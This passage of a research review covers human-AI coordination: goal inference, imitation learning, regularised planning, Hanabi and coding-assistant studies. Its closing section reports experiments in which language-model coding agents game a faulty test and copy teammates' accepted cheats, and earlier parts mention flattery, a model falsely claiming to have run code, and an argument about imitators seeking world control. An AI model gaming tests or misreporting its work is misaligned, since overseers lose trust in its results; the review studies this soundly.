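| What the agent counts as evidence | Belief in a lecture after its own three trips | After the partner brings a table |
|---|---|---|
| Its own actions and the partner's | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| The partner's actions only | 70% | 21% |

The first agent goes on carrying chairs, while the second switches to tables.

Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, points out that this drift can occur even between two explanations that predict the same responses from the world. If one gave the agent's action a higher probability, it gains credibility when the agent takes that action.

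Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built the correction into an assistant called CLIPS. It assumes that a human with goal $\theta$ has a plan $\pi_\theta$ for both players. An outside observer who watched the two working to such a plan could properly count both players' actions:

$$P(\theta \mid \text{history}) \propto P(\theta)\prod_t P(u_t \mid s_t, \theta)\; \pi_\theta(a^H_t, a^A_t \mid s_t)$$

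where $u_t$ is anything the human says at step $t$. But the assistant chose its own actions without knowing the plan, so it should count only the human's:

$$P(\theta \mid \text{history}, \mathrm{do}(a^A)) \propto P(\theta)\prod_t P(u_t \mid s_t, \theta)\; \pi_\theta(a^H_t \mid s_t)$$

The assistant's actions still affect the situation $s_t$, so it can learn from how the human responds to them, such as when the human carries the chairs back out.

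Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the uncorrected rule can mislead an assistant that is only waiting to see what the human does. Suppose the human is equally likely to want either of two gems. The plan for the first gem has the assistant moving on 90% of turns, and the plan for the second, which the human can get without help, has it waiting on 90%. After waiting for three turns, the assistant would be 99.9% sure that the human wanted the second gem, and so would have a reason to keep waiting.

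### How well the corrected assistant works

For each possible goal, CLIPS computes a plan and estimates how likely the human's actions are under that plan. If the human speaks, a language model estimates how likely those words are as a summary of part of the plan. CLIPS then takes the action with the lowest average cost across the goals.

The test used 30 problems in a grid game. A human wants one of four gems behind coloured doors, and the assistant can fetch keys or unlock doors. The human takes some steps and gives an instruction that may be ambiguous, such as asking for the red key when there are three. One hundred people also judged what the human wanted and how to help.

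| Who infers the goal | Probability given to the true goal | Chosen help that was right | Length of the resulting plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 97% | 1.00 |
| CLIPS using words only | 0.55 | 90% | 1.26 |
| CLIPS using actions only | 0.31 | 43% | 1.68 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 39% | – |
| Human raters | 0.67 | 83% | – |

On 25 household problems, CLIPS again did better than the versions that used only words or only actions, whose plans were about 30% longer. In one, the human puts three plates on a table and asks for forks and knives, so the assistant has to infer that it should bring three of each. The comparison with GPT-4V is weak evidence about today's models, which are far more capable.

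A variant of CLIPS picked one goal at random, weighted by its beliefs, and followed the plan for it, much as a copy that samples from the average would. Its plans were 9% longer in the grid game and 22% longer in the household problems. In one problem, the human asks the assistant to unlock a red door, but there are two. CLIPS chose the one that leads to both of the gems the human probably wants. The variant chose the other door 66% of the time, which could put one of those gems out of reach.

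These results support the system as a whole, but no experiment compared the corrected update with the uncorrected one, so only the argument supports the claim that the correction helps. The human partner in the tests of helpfulness was also simulated, though it did react to the assistant and continued alone once the assistant's behaviour looked ten times more likely to be random than helpful.

In the main tests, CLIPS stopped updating its beliefs after the instruction. When the actions-only version kept watching the human, the share of its help that was correct rose from 43% to 88% in the grid game. The full version also became slightly more helpful on average, apart from one household problem in which the assistant and the simulated human kept reacting to each other and never finished.

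## How closely an agent should stay to human behaviour

A partner who reacts to an agent has to anticipate its next action, and people are used to anticipating other people, so an agent that behaves like a person is easier to work with. It is also less likely to do something nobody wanted. But the closer it stays to human behaviour, the less it can use actions like bringing the crate.

### The case for copying

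Many joint tasks can be done in several equally good ways, as long as both sides choose the same one. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car at a four-way stop. The car should follow the convention drivers already use, even if it found another that worked just as well when practising with copies of itself. A copying agent learns such conventions without anyone writing them down.

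Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination*, measured how predictability affects a similar task. They recorded 3,456 games in which one person controlled a pedestrian and another a vehicle at the same crossing. This was not quite a shared-goal task, because each player had a separate score, but a collision sharply lowered both scores. In the games with the highest combined scores, it was clear early on who would cross first, whereas in the games that ended in a collision this stayed uncertain until late.

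However, an agent can be predictable without copying human behaviour. Yang and colleagues turned their findings into explicit principles, such as making the outcome clear early and letting the player with the advantage go first. In live play, people paired with an agent built on these principles scored 43% more than people paired with each other.

Copying also avoids the danger of pursuing a badly specified goal. If the workshop's designer forgot that floors get wet and entered 2 points for every use of the saw, an agent that maximised this score would saw in every round and actually earn −0.4. The copy would lose less, earning −0.22. Cohen and colleagues cite a proof that, when resources are limited, an agent that maximises a score covering only some of what people care about can do arbitrarily badly on the rest.

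The argument matters most for very capable agents. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity. An agent that did so would be a very poor imitation of a person, so training an agent to imitate people well makes that outcome less likely.

Cohen and Hutter answer six objections, including one from Yudkowsky. He argues that predicting people accurately requires decisions about what to think about, so a good predictor might contain a part that pursues accuracy as a goal, and that part might seek control over the world to get more computing power. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part would only have observed its choices affecting the calculation it belongs to. The simplest model of what those choices affect includes only that calculation, so the part would have no reason to try to influence anything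 outside it. This reply is plausible, but it depends on an assumption about how learned systems generalise, which they argue for but do not test.

The argument that copying a person is safe also requires the agent to be able to do what the person does, which Christiano's block-stacking robot could not. Even a capable imitator will occasionally do something the person never would, because a predictor has to assign such actions some probability.

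### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator to deal with those leftover probabilities. Earlier theory had assumed that the learner gets a fresh start after each run, like a driving agent that receives a new car after every crash. Their imitator has to learn on the job, in a world that never resets. At each step, it does the following:

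1. It keeps a weighted list of models of the person and updates the weights using only choices the person actually made. It therefore can't mistake its own actions for evidence.
2. It ranks the models by weight. A model counts as a leading model if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it.
3. Like the pessimistic predictor later based on it, it gives each action the lowest probability among the leading models and, with the remaining probability $\theta$, asks the person to choose.

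Suppose four models have weights of 60%, 30%, 9% and 1%, and $\alpha$ is 5%. The third model stays in the leading group because its weight is about 9% of the first three models' combined weight of 99%. The fourth is excluded because its weight is only 1% of the total.

The guarantee is easiest to see for a single step. If the true model is in the leading group, the lowest probability for an action can't be higher than the person's own probability $\pi_H(a)$. Adding the cases where the person is asked and chooses that action, the total probability is at most

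$$\pi_H(a) + \theta\,\pi_H(a) = (1+\theta)\,\pi_H(a)$$

The agent is therefore never more than twice as likely as the person to take any given action, and it never takes an action the person would never take. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda extend this to whole histories. They show that an event that is very unlikely when the person acts throughout stays unlikely when the imitator acts, though their upper bound on its probability shrinks only with a power of the logarithm of its probability under the person.

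The true model stays in the leading group forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$, where $w$ is its initial weight. With $m$ possible actions, the probabilities of asking satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \theta_t^3\right] \leq \frac{m}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

Questions therefore become rarer, but they need not stop. An imitator that asked with probability $1/\sqrt{t}$ at step $t$ could satisfy the bound and would still ask about 2,000 questions in the first million steps.

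A more cautious agent may also ask far more often. Making $\alpha$ ten times smaller makes the limit on the chance of losing the true model ten times smaller, but makes the limit on asking a thousand times larger.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested the imitator in a simulated travel agency. An employee chooses restaurants for three clients by deciding whether each restaurant should have features such as a Michelin star, and clients leave if the choices clearly don't match their tastes. The imitator considered 531,441 models of the employee, with $\alpha$ set to $10^{-14}$. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked an average of 487 questions and no client left. Clients wanted a restaurant at about three in eight steps, so the questions covered roughly 4% of the choices.

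If all the models start with equal weight, the theorem's limit on the sum is about $2 \times 10^{50}$, which is too loose to guarantee the low number of questions seen in the simulation. The simulation was also built to include the employee's true model, as the theory requires, but no list is likely to contain an exact match for a real person.

This imitator wouldn't solve the workshop's problems either. It asks when its leading models make different predictions about the person, not when it lacks information about the situation. After enough rounds, the models would all predict that the partner saws 80% of the time, so an imitator that couldn't see the floor would stop asking and saw on wet floors. The guarantee doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the person bases their choices on the same history that the imitator sees. The imitator would also never bring the crate, because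 the partner never does.

### Weighing value against human habit

An agent that is to use the crate has to take the score into account. Human-regularised planning does this with a penalty for departing from human behaviour. Jacob and colleagues introduced a version called piKL, which Laidlaw and colleagues later used to make their simulated Minecraft builder. If $\hat\pi_H$ is the human model and $v(a)$ the value of action $a$, the agent chooses the policy $\pi$ that maximises

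$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,v(a) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi_H)$$

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another can't improve the total. This requires $v(a)-\lambda\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\hat\pi_H(a)}$ to be the same for every action the agent takes, which gives

$$\pi(a) \propto \hat\pi_H(a)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{v(a)}{\lambda}\right)$$

The parameter $\lambda$ sets the penalty for departing from the human model. An agent with a very large $\lambda$ copies that model, while one with a very small $\lambda$ maximizes only value.

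Suppose the workshop agent has a slightly imprecise human model, which gives the crate a probability of 0.01, each part 0.10 and the saw 0.79. The agent sees neither the order nor the floor, so the values are 0.8 for the crate, 0.5 for each part and −0.4 for the saw. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the weights are

$$0.01\,e^{8} \approx 29.8, \qquad 0.10\,e^{5} \approx 14.8, \qquad 0.79\,e^{-4} \approx 0.014$$

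for the crate, each part and the saw. The total, counting both parts, is about 59.5, so the agent brings the crate half the time.

| Price of departing, λ | Brings crate | Fetches a part | Saws | Points per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 5% | 0% | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 50% | 0.02% | 0.65 |
| 0.3 | 10% | 75% | 15% | 0.40 |
| 1 | 3% | 37% | 60% | −0.03 |
| Pure copy | 1% | 20% | 79% | −0.21 |

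As $\lambda$ falls, the agent gives up the saw long before it adopts the crate. Adopting a rare good action takes a much larger departure from the human model than the moderate one needed to avoid a common bad action. If the model gave the crate a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.01, $\lambda$ would have to fall to about 0.057 before the agent brought the crate as often as it fetched parts.

If the human probability is exactly zero, the weight is zero at any $\lambda$, however valuable the crate is. The agent's best option is then to fetch parts, which earns 0.5.

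The same property protects the agent from errors in its values. Suppose a mistake in the score makes a harmful act look valuable, and the human model gives that act a probability of one in a million. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the agent would choose the act half the time if its apparent value were only about 1.8 points. At $\lambda = 1$, the apparent value would have to be about 13.7. If the human probability were exactly zero, the agent would never choose the act.

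A $\lambda$ small enough to allow the crate also allows fairly small scoring errors to change the agent's behaviour. The formula treats a neglected good idea and a scoring mistake alike, because both appear as rare actions with high values. How small $\lambda$ should be depends on how far the designer trusts the values. Cohen and colleagues cite an earlier study of agents trained on an imperfect reward, in which the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation took the agent further from its starting policy.

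### What the penalty measures

The form of the penalty matters as well as its size. The piKL penalty becomes infinite if the agent takes an action to which the human model gives zero probability. Dizdarević and colleagues used the reverse divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat\pi_H \,\|\, \pi)$, to keep their simulated Hanabi players close to human play. The reverse divergence becomes infinite if the agent never takes an action that people take, but it doesn't forbid new actions.

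Suppose the human model is exact in the workshop, so it assigns probability zero to the crate, 0.1 to each part and 0.8 to the saw. The table compares the best policies at $\lambda = 0.1$.

| Divergence in the penalty | Brings crate | Fetches a part | Saws | Points per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent from human, as in piKL | 0% | 99.95% | 0.05% | 0.50 |
| Human from agent | 87% | 7% | 7% | 0.70 |

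The reverse penalty lets the agent discover the crate but makes it keep sawing now and then, because people do. A designer might choose this penalty if the main concern is that the agent will forget human conventions, and the piKL penalty if the concern is that it will do things no person would do.

Capping the total variation distance instead would give little protection of either kind. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any event. With a cap of 5%, the agent could move 5% of its probability to whichever action scored highest, even if no person would ever take it. Cohen and colleagues show that this problem remains even when the human model is perfect.

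### Closer to people than a copy

An agent can depart from a clone and still stay close to human behaviour. Strong chess players look ahead, and a clone that only predicts the next move tends to miss some of that planning. Jacob and colleagues took a clone of chess players rated 1900 to 1999 and added a search guided by its probabilities. The clone alone predicted 53.2% of the players' moves, and the best search setting predicted 54.3%. In Go, search raised accuracy from 57.8% to 58.5%.

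The search also made the clones much stronger. With some settings, clones using search won more than 90% of their games against the clone alone while still predicting people's moves better than it did. But when the search was constrained least to stay close to the clone, its accuracy at predicting human chess moves fell to 52.4%, below the clone's own. Weighing value therefore makes an agent both stronger and more human-like up to a point, beyond which the two goals conflict.

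### Hanabi with real players

Hu, Wu and colleagues tested human-regularised planning with people in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, their 2022 study of Hanabi. They built their agent, piKL3, in three steps:

1. They cloned players from about 240,000 online games and used piKL with several values of $\lambda$ to generate stronger games in a similar style. A model trained on these games scored between 21.8 and 22.7 with its own copies, depending on $\lambda$, compared with 19.7 for the original clone.
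2. They trained a best response to this improved human model. During training, it chose the action with the highest sum of its estimated value and 0.1 times the logarithm of the action's probability under the original clone.
3. During play, a search corrected serious mistakes but otherwise stayed close to the agent from step 2.

The comparison agent was trained as a best response to the original clone, with no penalty for unusual play. It scored 23.2 with that clone, which Hu and colleagues took as a sign that the agent may have learned to exploit the clone's flaws.

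In the first experiment, 56 people of mixed ability played with a human expert and with each agent, in random order and without knowing which partner was which. Both agents paused before moving so that their speed wouldn't reveal that they weren't human.

| Participants | With a human expert | With the plain best response | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.5 | 16.7 | 17.2 |
| 17 beginners | 9.1 | 14.8 | 14.5 |
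| 23 intermediate players | 14.6 | 19.5 | 18.5 |
| 14 experts | 23.1 | 16.9 | 19.3 |

The two agents' results were too close to tell which was better. The total includes two newcomers, who scored zero in every game except one with piKL3 that earned 20 points. Without those points, the agents would have been almost level overall. The experts' scores with one another are the best evidence here for following conventions. Experts in this community share a few well-known systems of hints, and neither agent did as well as a partner who knew them.

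In a second experiment, experts alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games, this time knowing which was which. They averaged 22.2 points over 113 games with piKL3 and 21.2 over 111 games with the plain best response. They reached the maximum of 25 in 31.9% of games with piKL3 and 22.5% with the plain best response. Neither difference reached the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.097 for the average and p = 0.058 for perfect games).

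Even if the advantage is real, staying close to human play may explain only part of it. piKL3 also trained with a better human model and searched during play, and the researchers didn't have the budget to test these components separately.

### What people want from a partner

People might accept a lower score if their partner behaves more like them. Recent studies have found cases where people preferred weaker partners, but the partners' similarity to humans doesn't seem to be the main reason.

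In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025) had 287 people play a game in which a person and an agent catch moving targets for a joint score. They compared five agents built on the same planning algorithm. One ignored the person's intentions and went for whatever was most valuable. Another avoided any target the person was heading for, and a variant of it also concentrated on the low-value targets that people tended to skip.

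When targets were scarce, the agent that ignored people produced the highest team score, but people chose it in only 20% of comparisons and chose the agent that took low-value targets in 67%. People tended to prefer agents whose scores were close to their own, and when targets were scarce they disliked agents that took targets people were already chasing. Neither the person's own score nor the agent's had a noticeable effect on the choice.

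The most popular agents did the work that people left for them, which is the opposite of copying. An agent that waited before starting a plan, to resemble human decision-making, won only about half its comparisons. People tended to choose the agent whose playing style they rated as more like their own, but they gave those ratings after playing, so they may have seen more of themselves in agents they already liked.

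Considerate behaviour lowered scores little, if at all. The agent that simply avoided the person's targets scored close to the top when targets were scarce. When targets were plentiful, it scored slightly higher than the agent that ignored people, but the difference was not significant.

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) found a similarly weak link between score and preference among 241 Hanabi players. The correlation between the team's score and people's ratings of the agent's teamwork was 0.35, and excluding an agent that played at random lowered it to 0.20. Some of the highest ratings went to agents that had learned without data from human games, while a rule-based agent that used common human conventions did no better than one of the poorly rated learned agents.

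Other studies have found no conflict between score and preference. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), 66 people each played with three agents. The agent that predicted its partner's intentions scored 476 points on average, compared with 370 and 356 for the other two, and 73% of people ranked it first. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) reports that the agent with the highest team score was also rated better for trust and smooth teamwork than a best-response agent.

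It is still unknown whether people would choose a weaker partner because it was more human-like. Mayer and colleagues did not test a clone, and Siu and colleagues had to leave out two agents that imitate people because their developers had not released them. Tests with simulated partners can't answer the question either. According to *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026), researchers rarely check whether rankings from such tests hold with real people.

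People react strongly to moves that look like mistakes. Siu and colleagues gave players a button to mark questionable moves. Of the clicks that followed a card the agent had played, 43% were for cards that were unplayable given the information it had. A good move can provoke the same reaction if people don't see its point, as when observers at first took AlphaGo's famous move against Lee Sedol for an error. Siu and colleagues suggest either training agents to avoid such moves or explaining them to the partner in advance. In the workshop, an explanation would be enough. If the agent said that it couldn't see the order, its partner would understand why it kept bringing the crate.

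## Language-model assistants and agents that copy one another

Assistants built on language models can explain an odd choice in words and ask questions. They start out by copying people, because the first stage of their training is behaviour cloning on text. In later stages they copy different people, and then reward largely replaces copying, so a finished assistant may keep some of a copying agent's faults and lose others.

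### What each stage of training copies

In pre-training, a model learns to predict how documents such as books, code and forum discussions continue. If a user types "Plan a dinner for my team on Friday," a model with only this training may continue the request by adding that twelve people are coming, because the writer might well have said so next. This duplicates the user's work and guesses a number that only the user knows. The model can also learn outdated practices, such as calling deprecated functions.

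Developers then train the model on conversations in which someone writes as a helper, much as Laidlaw and colleagues did with one of their Minecraft assistants. The model now copies the helper instead of the user, so it answers the request rather than extending it. It can learn to ask questions if the example helpers ask them, but it will tend to guess if they rarely asked or knew more than the model can see. This training still doesn't teach the model to prefer a good reply that no helper gave.

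In the third stage, developers reward replies for their results. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes a common version, in which a second model learns which replies people prefer and its scores serve as the reward. For code, the reward can come from running tests. Training now reinforces whatever scored well, even if no person wrote it, so this is no longer copying. The model can learn useful actions that were missing from the examples if it tries them often enough. It can also learn to ask questions, but only if the reward counts what happens after the user answers.

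Rewarding a model for high human ratings can encourage flattery, as Sharma and colleagues note, and a model rewarded for passing tests may learn to exploit them.

Some human habits remain after all three stages. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters and that later training refines one of them, the assistant. It notes that a Claude model wrote of "our ancestors" when explaining why humans crave sugar, and that OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. A human helper could have said either truthfully. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour this account explains.

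Assistants also lack some habits that human helpers have. *(Computer) Vision in Action* (Rudaz, Nino Carreras and colleagues, 2026) compares two recordings of a blind woman searching a blanket for a stain, first with a voice assistant and then with an experienced human helper on the phone. Unlike the voice assistant, the human took the initiative when something relevant came into the camera's view. Two short recordings of one person can't show how common this difference is.

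### Losing the thread in long conversations

An early guess can do lasting damage if the assistant builds on it. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) tested 15 models on six kinds of task, giving them the instructions either all at once or piece by piece. Performance was 39% lower on average when the instructions came in pieces. The models often filled in missing details, produced a full answer too soon and then relied on it. The agent in the hall made the same mistake when it took the chairs it had carried in as a sign that the event was a lecture.

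In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model's own earlier replies harm its last one. They took finished conversations from five models, replaced every reply except the last with a neutral acknowledgement, and had the model write its last reply again. Scores rose by an average of only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. But replacing every reply also removes useful work, so the average may hide the damage that bad replies do. When they replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly, 63.7% of the conversations had at least one reply whose replacement improved the result, though most individual replacements changed nothing. Rerunning a conversation can also improve the result by chance, but a check with one of the models found gains beyond those from chance.

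The simulated users in such tests may exaggerate the problem. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) argues that tentative early answers aren't simply errors, and that the simulated users are too passive because they leave wrong assumptions uncorrected. Rewriting the users' messages to fit what they meant recovered much of the lost performance. Tests of clarifying questions can err in the other direction, because busy people are less cooperative than the simulated users. Huang, Deng and colleagues report in *How to Enable Effective Cooperation Between Humans and NLP Models* (2025) that researchers often rely on fully cooperative simulated users, who may have instructions to answer every question truthfully.

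The loss still appears in more recent tests. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, gave ten models 750 multi-step factual questions. Without a search tool, the models' average score fell by 17% when the clues arrived over several turns. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 to 59.0 out of 100 between the first answer and the second, although follow-up questions may be harder. None of these studies traces the loss to a particular stage of training, so copying is only one possible cause.

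### An assistant that stops when the user has a choice to make

Code assistants can see the program so far, but they constantly have to guess what the programmer intends. If an assistant writes a long block on a wrong guess, the programmer has to find the error and fix it. Asking would help, but frequent questions interrupt the work. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to write the predictable parts and then stop.

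Their method, Empower, aims to increase the user's empowerment, meaning how much the user's actions influence what happens next. They adapted a measure from *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024). For a program that so far consists of the text $\ell_{1:n}$, it is

$$I(\ell^H_{n+1};\, \ell^+ \mid \ell_{1:n})$$

Here $\ell^H_{n+1}$ is the next token (a word or part of a word) that the user would write, and $\ell^+$ is later text. The mutual information $I$ is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If every programmer would write the same next token, the user's choice carries no information and the measure is zero. The assistant should write such tokens itself, so that the user gets to a point where their choices matter sooner. The assistant can do this without knowing what the user is trying to build.

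Mutual information is hard to calculate for text, but it can't exceed the entropy of the next token:

$$I(\ell^H_{n+1};\, \ell^+ \mid \ell_{1:n}) = H(\ell^H_{n+1} \mid \ell_{1:n}) - H(\ell^H_{n+1} \mid \ell^+, \ell_{1:n}) \leq H(\ell^H_{n+1} \mid \ell_{1:n})$$

Ellis and colleagues estimate this entropy from a single sample, the text that the programmer actually wrote. They use the negative logarithm of the probability that an untrained copy of the assistant, $\hat\pi$, gives to that text. This copy sees the program so far but not the problem it is meant to solve. From each recorded program, they pick a random starting point and take the longest continuation that stays below a threshold $\eta$:

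$$i^* = \max\{\, i : -\log_2 \hat\pi(\ell_{n+1:n+i} \mid \ell_{1:n}) < \eta \,\}$$

The assistant then learns to write exactly those $i^*$ tokens. At $\eta = 0.32$, the whole continuation must have a probability above about 80%. If the next five tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.50, the combined probability is 82% for the first four and 41% for all five, so the assistant learns to write four and stop.

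Empower is still behaviour cloning, since the assistant learns to reproduce text its partner wrote. Like the imitate-then-commit strategy, it limits how long the copying goes on. It copies where the next step hardly depends on anything hidden and leaves the rest to the user. But it can't learn to produce useful code that the user would never write, and it doesn't account for how much harm a mistake would do. In the workshop, a threshold of 75% would train an agent to saw even though it can't see the floor, because its partner saws 80% of the time. Mistakes do much less harm in a code editor, where the programmer can reject a bad suggestion.

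### Results with simulated and real programmers

Ellis and colleagues trained on 4,138 programming problems, each with one attempted solution. The same language model generated these solutions and later simulated the programmer, so the simulated tests involved no human writing. In each round, the assistant suggested some code and the simulated programmer accepted or rejected it, then added up to 10 tokens. The main baselines were untrained assistants and plain copies, which learned to write a fixed or random number of the programmer's next tokens. The table shows the percentage of 554 new problems that each pair solved.

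| Simulated programmer | Assistant model | Empower | Plain copy, 20 tokens | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | 28.2 | 9.7 | 17.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 8B | 21.8 | 16.7 | 18.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 14B | 24.9 | 14.5 | 16.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | 17.6 | 7.0 | 6.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 8B | 17.8 | 8.6 | 9.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 14B | 17.0 | 8.8 | 8.6 |

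Training an assistant to copy the programmer's next 20 tokens made it worse with the first programmer and hardly changed it with the second. Empower learned from the same programs, so its advantage must come from which parts of them it copied. Empower's lead was smallest over an untrained Qwen3 8B limited to writing at most 10 tokens, which reached 19.8% with the first programmer. Empower also came first in every pairing on a score that multiplies each success by $0.999^{\,0.1R + 0.5W}$, where $R$ and $W$ are the numbers of tokens the programmer had to read and write.

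The abstract reports an average improvement of 192% over a plain copy. Only one of the six pairings comes close to that, and the average improvement over the 20-token copy is about 107%. The abstract of the conference version omits the 192% figure. The baselines don't include the simulated programmer working alone, so the results can't show how much any of these assistants helped.

Eighteen people then tried two assistants based on Llama 3.1 8B, without knowing which was which. One was Empower, with a much looser threshold of $\eta = 4$, and the other was the untrained model limited to 20 tokens.

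| | Empower | Untrained, 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would most enjoy using it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The differences in preference, acceptance and deletion were all statistically significant. These figures imply that each person accepted about 17 suggestions from Empower and 21 from the other assistant, so people preferred the one that contributed less. They may have liked shorter, less frequent suggestions. The study had no plain copy for comparison, and Ellis and colleagues don't report whether people solved more problems with Empower.

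### Is empowerment a good measure of help?

A choice can carry a lot of information without mattering to anyone. If a programmer names a variable "total" instead of "sum", that word will reappear throughout the program, so a measure of influence over later text will count the choice even though the program works equally well either way. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object more generally that such measures aren't tied to people's ability to attain goals and ignore the limits of human planning and the interests of other people.

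Their alternative starts from a list of goals that a person might have. If $C_g$ is the chance that the person attains goal $g$, with a discount for delay, the person's power is

$$\log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,2}$$

when the one adjustable exponent has its suggested value of 2. Two goals that the person can certainly attain give 1 bit of power, while four goals with a 50% chance each give 0 bits. The measure therefore rewards dependable options over a larger number of doubtful ones. It also requires a list of possible goals and a model of how people pursue them, whereas Empower needs only text.

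Helping one person can also take choices away from another. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps booking scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for everyone else to meet. In the paper's simulated grids, an assistant moved boxes to help a user while a bystander tried to reach other places. The bystander had less empowerment than with a reference assistant in 27% to 96% of the layouts, depending on the assistant's objective and abilities.

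Users may like an assistant that doesn't empower them. Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that a user might form false beliefs, or hand over judgements and decisions that should reflect their own values. Severe cases of the most common kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe signs received more approval than average. Some users, for example, asked for complete romantic messages and apparently sent them word for word. The participants' preference for Empower therefore shows that they enjoyed it, but not that it gave them more influence over the finished program, which the Empower study didn't measure.

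### How cheating spreads through a team

Language-model agents increasingly work in teams, where one agent can read what another has done and copy it. Copying can spread good ideas, as it did when people copied the programs' plan in the network game, but it can also spread reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading.

Vaid (2026) studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, which reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions forbade special treatment of test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input. In many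 of the experiments, agents could also read a record of their teammates' code, usually with each entry marked as accepted or rejected. The rates below come from several experiments with the model GPT-5.6 Luna, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent had seen | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work in the team record | 4% |
| No code, but a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
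| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat with no mark | 64% |
| A teammate's cheat after an AI reviewer's decision, nearly always a rejection | 34% |

The contrast between 94% and 4% appears to come from teams whose records filled with live teammates' work. Some problems may have tempted every agent on a team to cheat, which would widen the gap. Stronger evidence comes from experiments in which Vaid controlled what the record contained. In one, 44% of agents cheated when the record contained no accepted cheat, and 96% did when it contained one. Seeing the cheat still had a large effect, but much of the rise from 7% had already happened without it, probably because the agents had read the sentence about acceptance.

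Marking a cheat as rejected reduced copying, but most agents still copied it. The odds of cheating were about 22 times higher when the record marked the cheat as accepted than when it marked the cheat as rejected, reversed the acceptance or gave no mark. Cheating can remain common even with a ratio that large, since a fall from 96% to 52% would produce it. The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw the results went on to cheat.

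Claude Opus 5.5, however, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. By contrast, Vaid found that GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% with no accepted cheat in the record to 86% with one, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 17% to 58%. Which models copy most may depend on the task, because Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. They also showed that small open models that had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning could pass the habit on to stronger models.

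### Copying the cheat or learning that it is allowed

An agent that sees a teammate cheat might do the same because the teammate's code shows how, or because the cheating was accepted, which suggests that it is allowed. Vaid's design only partly separates these explanations.

It does show that permission matters. Changing only the mark, and not the code, changed the rate of cheating. Even when there was no cheat to copy, the sentence about acceptance raised cheating from 4 of 68 agents to 30 of 68. In their written reasoning, agents often said they cheated because of the acceptance, although such reasoning can leave out the real cause.

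It is harder to explain why agents copied cheats that were marked as rejected in the record. They may have used the method and ignored the rejection. Consistent with this, showing lone agents a working cheat with no author raised cheating from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. But a rejected cheat also shows that a teammate was willing to try it, and agents may assume that an unmarked cheat is tolerated. Every cheating agent in that experiment wrote its own code, so the agents had at least adapted the idea.

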